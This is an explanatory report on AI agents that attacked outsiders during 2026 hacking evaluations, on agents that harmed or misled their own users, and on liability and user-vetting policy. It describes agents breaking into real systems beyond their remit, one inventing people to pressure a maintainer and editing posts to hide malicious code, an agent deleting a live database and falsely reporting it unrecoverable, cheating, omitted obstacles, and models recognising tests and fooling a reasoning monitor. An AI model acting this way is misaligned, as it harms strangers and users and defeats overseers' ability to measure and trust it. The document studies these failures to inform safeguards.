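An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. A companion chatbot mainly harms the person talking to it, but an agent can also harm people who have never heard of it or its user. In 2026, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked strangers' computer systems without being asked to, while developers or official testers were measuring the agents' hacking ability.

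### Four intrusions by Claude

Developers often measure an agent's hacking ability with an exercise called capture the flag, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find secret information, the flag. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this prompted the company to search its own records. Among about 141,000 test runs, it found three intrusions within two days. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

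An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online. The instructions also did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to find out what the models could do without them.

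| Model | What it did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The owners of those systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company, and presumably its users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program on a public software repository, where 15 systems installed it | Mainly a security company, whose live database it entered |
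| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and then stopped | That company |

The two companies Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic believes all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it, so the harm was smaller than it might have been.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then reasoned that the internet must be fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. In September Anthropic published an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised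 about 1% of them.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped when it realised that it had reached a real company. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September, it called the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had kept going when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

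### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, which was then its standard practice, and had the developers' filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

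In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

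AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the attacks, because agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still treated the people there as part of the test.

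Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulation to test whether better information would have stopped it. During a long job, an agent periodically summarises its work so far. The researchers paused the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added to its summary up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then resumed the run 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.

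Adding clarifications to the summary did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so by the rule of three its true rate in this set-up was at least about 88%. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but copies that resumed the task without being asked went on attacking.

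When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", only three of 25 copies continued. The ban worked much better than information alone. These additions appeared only in the agent's own summary, so the ban might have worked even better as an instruction from the user.

A ban may also become less effective as a run goes on. In Anthropic's replays of its Mythos 5 case, the model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. When it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a user who sets limits at the start of such a run may not be able to rely on them by the end.

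### The cases at Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside organisation during a hacking test. The model exploited a flaw in that organisation's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta did not name the victim. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner for the model's internet access. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company contained its models and who could authorise tests with weaker safeguards.

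Google's case became public in September. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, after guessing a password or finding login details that somebody had left in public. Irregular had run these tests too, and the model reached real systems because a fictional target again shared its name with a real business and the test machines again had internet access by mistake, according to 吴 (2026), in *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying the model had entered websites "it thought were part of the test".

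Google said that Gemini had stopped once it detected that it was in real companies' systems, and that it had done no damage. Google had known about the intrusions since late July but did not disclose them until journalists asked. It said it had no need to, because nobody had been harmed. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, points out that Google had until then been one of the few large AI developers not to have disclosed such a lapse.

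### Trusted users and careless tests

The users in these cases were about as well vetted as users can be. Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing their own models, and AISI is part of the British government. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. A background check on the testers would have found nothing wrong. Being trusted made AISI's tests more dangerous, because developers would not otherwise have let it switch off their filters.

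Like the owners of hijacked cameras, the testers unknowingly supplied the machines for attacks on strangers. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the first of its cases. But the testers had chosen to run software that could attack people, and they had full records of what it did.

Many security experts therefore blame the tests more than the models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were treating quite different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, the machines at Anthropic and Meta were online by accident, and AISI had granted access deliberately. He thought all the cases shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions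 on its agents' network access. TechSpot reports that Anthropic itself spoke of a "failure of operational security".

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. It also found that the filters in its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it examined in depth. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work in October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

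Careful operators can prevent a lot of harm, but only from hazards they know about. AISI, for example, had not thought it necessary to tell a model with alignment training to avoid deceiving strangers. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the reasoning led it to classify the victims as simulated. Most companies that use agents have far less expertise than these testers.

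Anthropic and AISI doubt that such attacks are happening in ordinary use, where nobody asks the agent to hack anything and the filters are on. In everyday work, an agent is more likely to harm the person who gave it the job.

### Agents that harm or mislead their own users

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, falsely, that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it himself, but a more trusting user might have given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically, which protects users whether or not the agent follows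 instructions.

Research suggests that the Lemkin case was not isolated. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani et al., 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that were ambiguous, contradictory or unwise in context. On average, the models went ahead anyway in about 81% of them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones et al., 2026) automatically reworded ordinary requests while keeping them harmless, and found hundreds of cases of agents responding with harmful actions. Both studies searched for situations in which agents go wrong, so their results don't show how often this happens to a typical user.

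False or incomplete reports are harder for users to deal with than visible mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to add up a year's expenses, and the file for March is missing. The accountant loses a few minutes if the agent stops and explains, but may file a false tax return in good faith if it totals the other 11 months without mentioning the gap. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

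Some agents cheat far more often than others. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times Astra's rate. If these rates applied to ordinary work, somebody who gave an agent 20 tasks a week would have about a 15% chance of at least one instance of cheating each week with Astra, and 57% with Fable. The rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, since a company that measures cheating will choose tasks where cheating is easy.

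### Models that recognise a test

Developers rely on pre-release tests to find such behaviour, but Anthropic concedes that its own tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the intrusions. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the rules. New tests can include such exercises, but they will reveal little if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

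Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations that it takes for real, never misbehaves when it suspects a safety test, and suspects one in a share a of tests. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If r is 10% and the model recognises 20% of the tests, developers will measure a rate of 8%. If its successor has the same r but recognises 98% of the tests, they will measure 0.2%. The new model will look 40 times safer, but its users will be in as much danger as before. Volkswagen misled regulators in the same way, with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

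The same problem makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, but the later Claude models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or less. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and the later models did so much more often.

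Other developers face the same difficulty. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research, an outside tester, saw signs of test recognition more often in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did.

A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may attack victims it correctly believes are imaginary when it would have spared real ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Its attack rate in the eight-model comparison was 32%, but in 89% of runs it also wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

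The attacks matter even if the models thought their targets were simulated. Mythos 5 also described the real maintainer as simulated, and attacked that person. OpenAI has found that models claim to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its staff's real work with them. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real will therefore sometimes behave badly in the real world.

### Who is legally responsible

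The Record reports that the intrusions raised questions about liability and disclosure. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If anyone is responsible for an act that nobody requested, it must be the user, the developer or a company between them, such as Irregular.

Criminal law will rarely help, because hacking offences generally require intent. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, the offender must mean to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. Testers who thought their agent was attacking a fictional company had no such intention. Prosecutors could more easily use these laws against somebody who deliberately sent an agent to attack a stranger's computer.

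In civil law, a victim can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Since July 2026, it has been much harder for a tester to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent inventing people to deceive a programmer. A company that runs a hacking agent online without filters or monitoring would probably struggle to defend itself. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge software by its behaviour and not look for intentions inside it. Courts would compare that behaviour with what the law expects of a reasonable person, and hold the people and companies behind the software to that standard.

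Companies have tried to blame the software. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not set out how developers and users should share the cost, and each can still argue that the other was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

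Only individuals can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so the companies that these agents broke into could not use it. A user whose own agent destroys business data will usually have to rely on the contract with the developer, and developers tend to write those contracts to limit what they owe.

It would make sense for the developer and the user to share the cost, because the developer trains the model, while the user decides what it can reach and whether anyone watches it. If only one side had to pay, the other would have less reason to prevent harm, whether by fixing a reckless model or by keeping the agent away from a live database. The British rule that makes two banks split a fraud refund could serve as a template, with courts free to shift the balance when the agent's records show who was careless. Victims would need to know about the intrusion and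 have a right to see those records.

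## What user vetting can still do when the AI is the danger

The testers whose agents broke into strangers' systems in 2026 would have passed almost any background check. AI developers nevertheless vet more of their customers than they did a year ago, and some researchers want the companies that rent out computing power to do the same. Most of this vetting is meant to stop people who would misuse AI. It does much less to stop a model with aims of its own, although some of the information it collects could still be useful.

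### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers, as banks do. They wanted to close this gap, let officials know who was building potentially dangerous models, and give them early warning of sudden advances.

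The checks would apply only to customers above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting near the amount of computing that trained models such as GPT-4. A provider can work out a customer's total from its bills, without seeing any code or data:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds rented

10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A common estimate for GPT-4's training is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without completing the checks.

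Customers would supply their company registration, tax number and list of directors, and say roughly what they wanted the chips for. They would also give the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would report customers to the government if, for example, their funding was unclear, they had strong links to a country of concern, or they wanted far more computing power than today's best models need.

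Customers might evade such a scheme by splitting their orders. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some bank customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer who divided the order above equally among five cloud companies would use about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations at each, just under a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵. Providers could catch this by comparing records, though competition law may limit what they can share. Splitting is also inconvenient, because training works best on one large cluster of connected chips. Shell companies may be a bigger problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule would reveal who owned them, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

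In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, to prevent malicious use of AI models. The AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the rule.

Some of the same checks have come through export controls instead. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that American firms must treat a request to train AI for a customer based in China as a red flag and investigate further. The law firm Pillsbury describes chip-export terms that cover the buyer's own know-your-customer procedures and the identity of remote customers in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These rules target hostile countries,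 so they would not hinder a reckless developer in California.

### Models reserved for vetted customers

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use it to find flaws in important software before attackers did. More than 40 other organisations got access. By June more than 200 companies and governments had it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

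Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that customers have been able to apply for since October. Each level loosens the filters that normally block hacking requests.

| Level | Who can apply | Main requirements | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, and a description of their security work | No default limit |
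| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Also proof of expertise, such as an accreditation, staff certificates or a past test report, and background checks on staff | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government | 25 |

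Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and it bans some acts at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a careful programmer or from a thief with stolen code. Checking who is asking gives OpenAI some extra evidence about the purpose. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, and since September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The passkey makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved user's account.

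A few approved customers can use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Vetting here mostly determines who gets a more obedient model.

### An honest customer and a model with its own aims

Suppose a hospital passes every check and uses one of these models to look for security flaws in its computer systems. If the model has an aim of its own, the hospital's honesty doesn't change that aim. Approving the hospital even removes some obstacles to it, because the model now runs with looser filters inside a network that holds patients' records.

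An AI could also get help from people who are not its users. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined an AI that finds someone online whom it can pay or fool into doing a physical task for it. This helper has a real name and a clean record, and may sincerely believe the job is legitimate, so an identity check would pass them just as banks' checks pass an unwitting money mule.

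A check on the order or the act can still work, because it does not depend on what the helper believes. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones, whoever the customer is. In the British government's test, Mythos 5 invented several people to vouch for its malicious code, but the project's maintainer still rejected it. Such checks fail when the dangerous order looks harmless, and a very capable AI would presumably be good at disguising it. But the AI has to deceive an inspector who is looking for danger, which should be harder than deceiving someone who wants a job.

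The vetting programmes already include a few checks of this kind. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. The teams must also attest that they control what their machines can reach on the internet. This second condition addresses the mistake behind Anthropic's own four incidents. But a team could attest to this in good faith and still be wrong, as Anthropic was when it believed its test machines were offline.

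OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about the user, the systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. These checks are sensible, but the model may not stay on the approved target. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

### Where vetting can still help

Of the purposes of user vetting, stopping misuse has the best evidence, though most of it comes from guns, where dealer checks seem to reduce homicides. The AI vetting programmes are less than a year old, and nobody can count the attacks they have prevented. Their effect will probably fade, since OpenAI expects many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available, including some that anyone can download. Vetting may still give defenders a useful head start. In the weeks before its restricted release, Mythos Preview found thousands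 of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that the system's maintainers fixed before attackers could get the same help.

Finding the developers of risky models would help even if their customers were all honest, because it would direct inspectors to the source of the danger. A cloud company can also cut off a developer's computing power at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The United States has not tried this kind of vetting on the scale that Egan and Heim proposed, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. It would also leave gaps. The largest developers increasingly use their own data centres, which a rule for cloud companies would miss unless it also covered in-house computing. Some dangerous models need little computing power, and providers cannot always tell whether a customer is training a new model or running an old one.

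Customer records would help a developer warn people after a fault, and car recalls are good evidence of this. But a working email address is enough for a warning, so the developer doesn't need users' passports for this purpose.

The cases give little reason to expect that choosing competent operators will prevent attacks by their agents. The certificates that Anthropic accepts show that someone can attack a computer system, not that they can supervise an agent that does it for them. AISI's testers were experts, and their agents still carried out attacks. An applicant's ability to keep an agent offline and watch it while it runs is probably more relevant than a hacking certificate.

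Egan and Heim add in a footnote that identity checks could keep an AI acting for itself from getting accounts and computing power. This use seems worthwhile but is untested.

### Proof of personhood and IDs for agents

Ordinary identity checks reveal a person's name, though a website may only need to know that the user is a real person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, in *Personhood credentials* (2024), propose a way to prove this without giving a name. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. When the person joins a website, their device proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there. It can stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, but it can't learn their name or match their account with one on another site.

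If the site had required a credential of this kind, it would have been harder for Mythos 5 to invent supporters for its code. The credential does not show that a human is making the decisions, though, because people can lend or sell their credentials, and an honest person can use one on behalf of an AI that has deceived them. Its main benefit is to limit how many accounts an AI can open, since a thousand accounts would require the help of a thousand people.

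Somebody also has to issue the credentials. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues them by scanning people's irises, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there in March 2024. A government issuer would avoid the scans but could deny credentials to people it disliked. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, which reduces this danger but lets one person collect several credentials.

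Other researchers would label the AI instead. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, such as its safety certification. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes adapting existing login technology so that a website could verify whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

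Agent IDs would be most useful after something has gone wrong. A company that found strange activity in its records could use the agent's ID to look up whom to call. If the agent had carried a permission limited to one test system, other systems could also have detected that it wasn't authorized to use them. All this depends on websites treating unlabelled agents with suspicion, because an agent that ignores its instructions may not present its ID either. Websites would then need a way to tell unlabelled agents from people, such as proof of personhood.

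### Why obedient models may need more vetting

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing misalignment may increase misuse, because a criminal cannot carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions or pursues its own goals. They are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass people at every kind of intellectual work, but they think the same may be true of today's models.

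The trade-off depends on the technique. Training a model on people's ratings tends to make it more helpful and honest, which also makes dangerous advice more useful. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them. Another technique makes a model more honest by directly changing its internal activity, and someone with access to the model can use the same method to make it less honest. Safety researchers often want models to accept correction, but this also lets whoever controls the system redirect it towards a bad goal.

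The trade-off may not be inevitable. A model that weighed everyone's interests, not only its user's, could refuse to harm outsiders. Training a model to behave consistently when people try to trick it might reduce misuse without making it more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept these possibilities and call their own conclusion speculative. Still, GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that some customers want a model that refuses less, and that a developer will sell them one.

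If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, user vetting will matter more as alignment improves, because malicious users will account for more of the remaining harm. But vetting will not reach a model's designers, who do not need a customer account. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward case of misuse.

They also list know-your-customer rules among the measures that might reduce both misuse and misalignment. They cite Egan and Heim's scheme, which covers developers who rent computing power, and the claim is plausible for that scheme. It is much less convincing for checks on people who use a finished model.

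### Privacy, exclusion and false reassurance

Identity checks on customers carry the same risk of leaks as age checks on companion apps. Anthropic uses a company called Persona for its checks. Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, and does not train models on them. TechRadar reports that some users were still worried. The risk seems acceptable for a professional testing a bank's defences, but less so for someone asking a chatbot about an illness.

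Vetting also keeps out honest people. Anthropic accepts only physical documents, so a digital driving licence doesn't qualify. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work to join the red-team level, so a new firm with excellent staff would have to wait. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. When a private company decides who gets the best defensive tools first, well-connected applicants are likely to do better.

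An order to exclude some users can lead a company to exclude all of them. On 12 June the United States barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round Fable's filters. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic could not quickly verify anyone's nationality, so it cut off every customer. Access returned on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A register of every user's nationality would have kept the models available to Americans, but it would also have made it easier for the government to exclude foreigners for longer. The government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according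 to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

The earlier harm formula can show when vetting is worth these costs. Suppose that checks stop a share s of malicious users and that honest customers take their places. If c is the average cost per applicant, including lost privacy and the work that wrongly rejected people can't do, vetting is worthwhile when

s × p × (m − d) > c

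Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious and would do $1 million of damage with a powerful hacking model, while the model does $1,000 of harm through each honest user. Suppose also that vetting stops half of the malicious applicants and honest users take their places. Vetting then prevents about $50 of harm per applicant, so a $20 check is worthwhile. If a malicious applicant could do only $10,000 of damage, as might be true of an ordinary chatbot, vetting would prevent about 45 cents of harm per applicant and would not be worth $20. These invented numbers support vetting for a few dangerous abilities, but not for all AI use.

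Even in the first case, vetting removes less than 5% of the harm, although a developer could still correctly decide that it pays for itself. Among 10,000 applicants, the one criminal would do $1 million of damage, while the model would do about $10 million through the honest customers.

The developer could also undo the benefit by trusting approved customers too much. The checks in this example save about $30 per applicant after their own costs. If the developer loosens the filters for approved customers, and the harm the model does through each of them rises from $1,000 to more than about $1,030, the programme does more harm than good unless the extra work those customers do is worth the difference.
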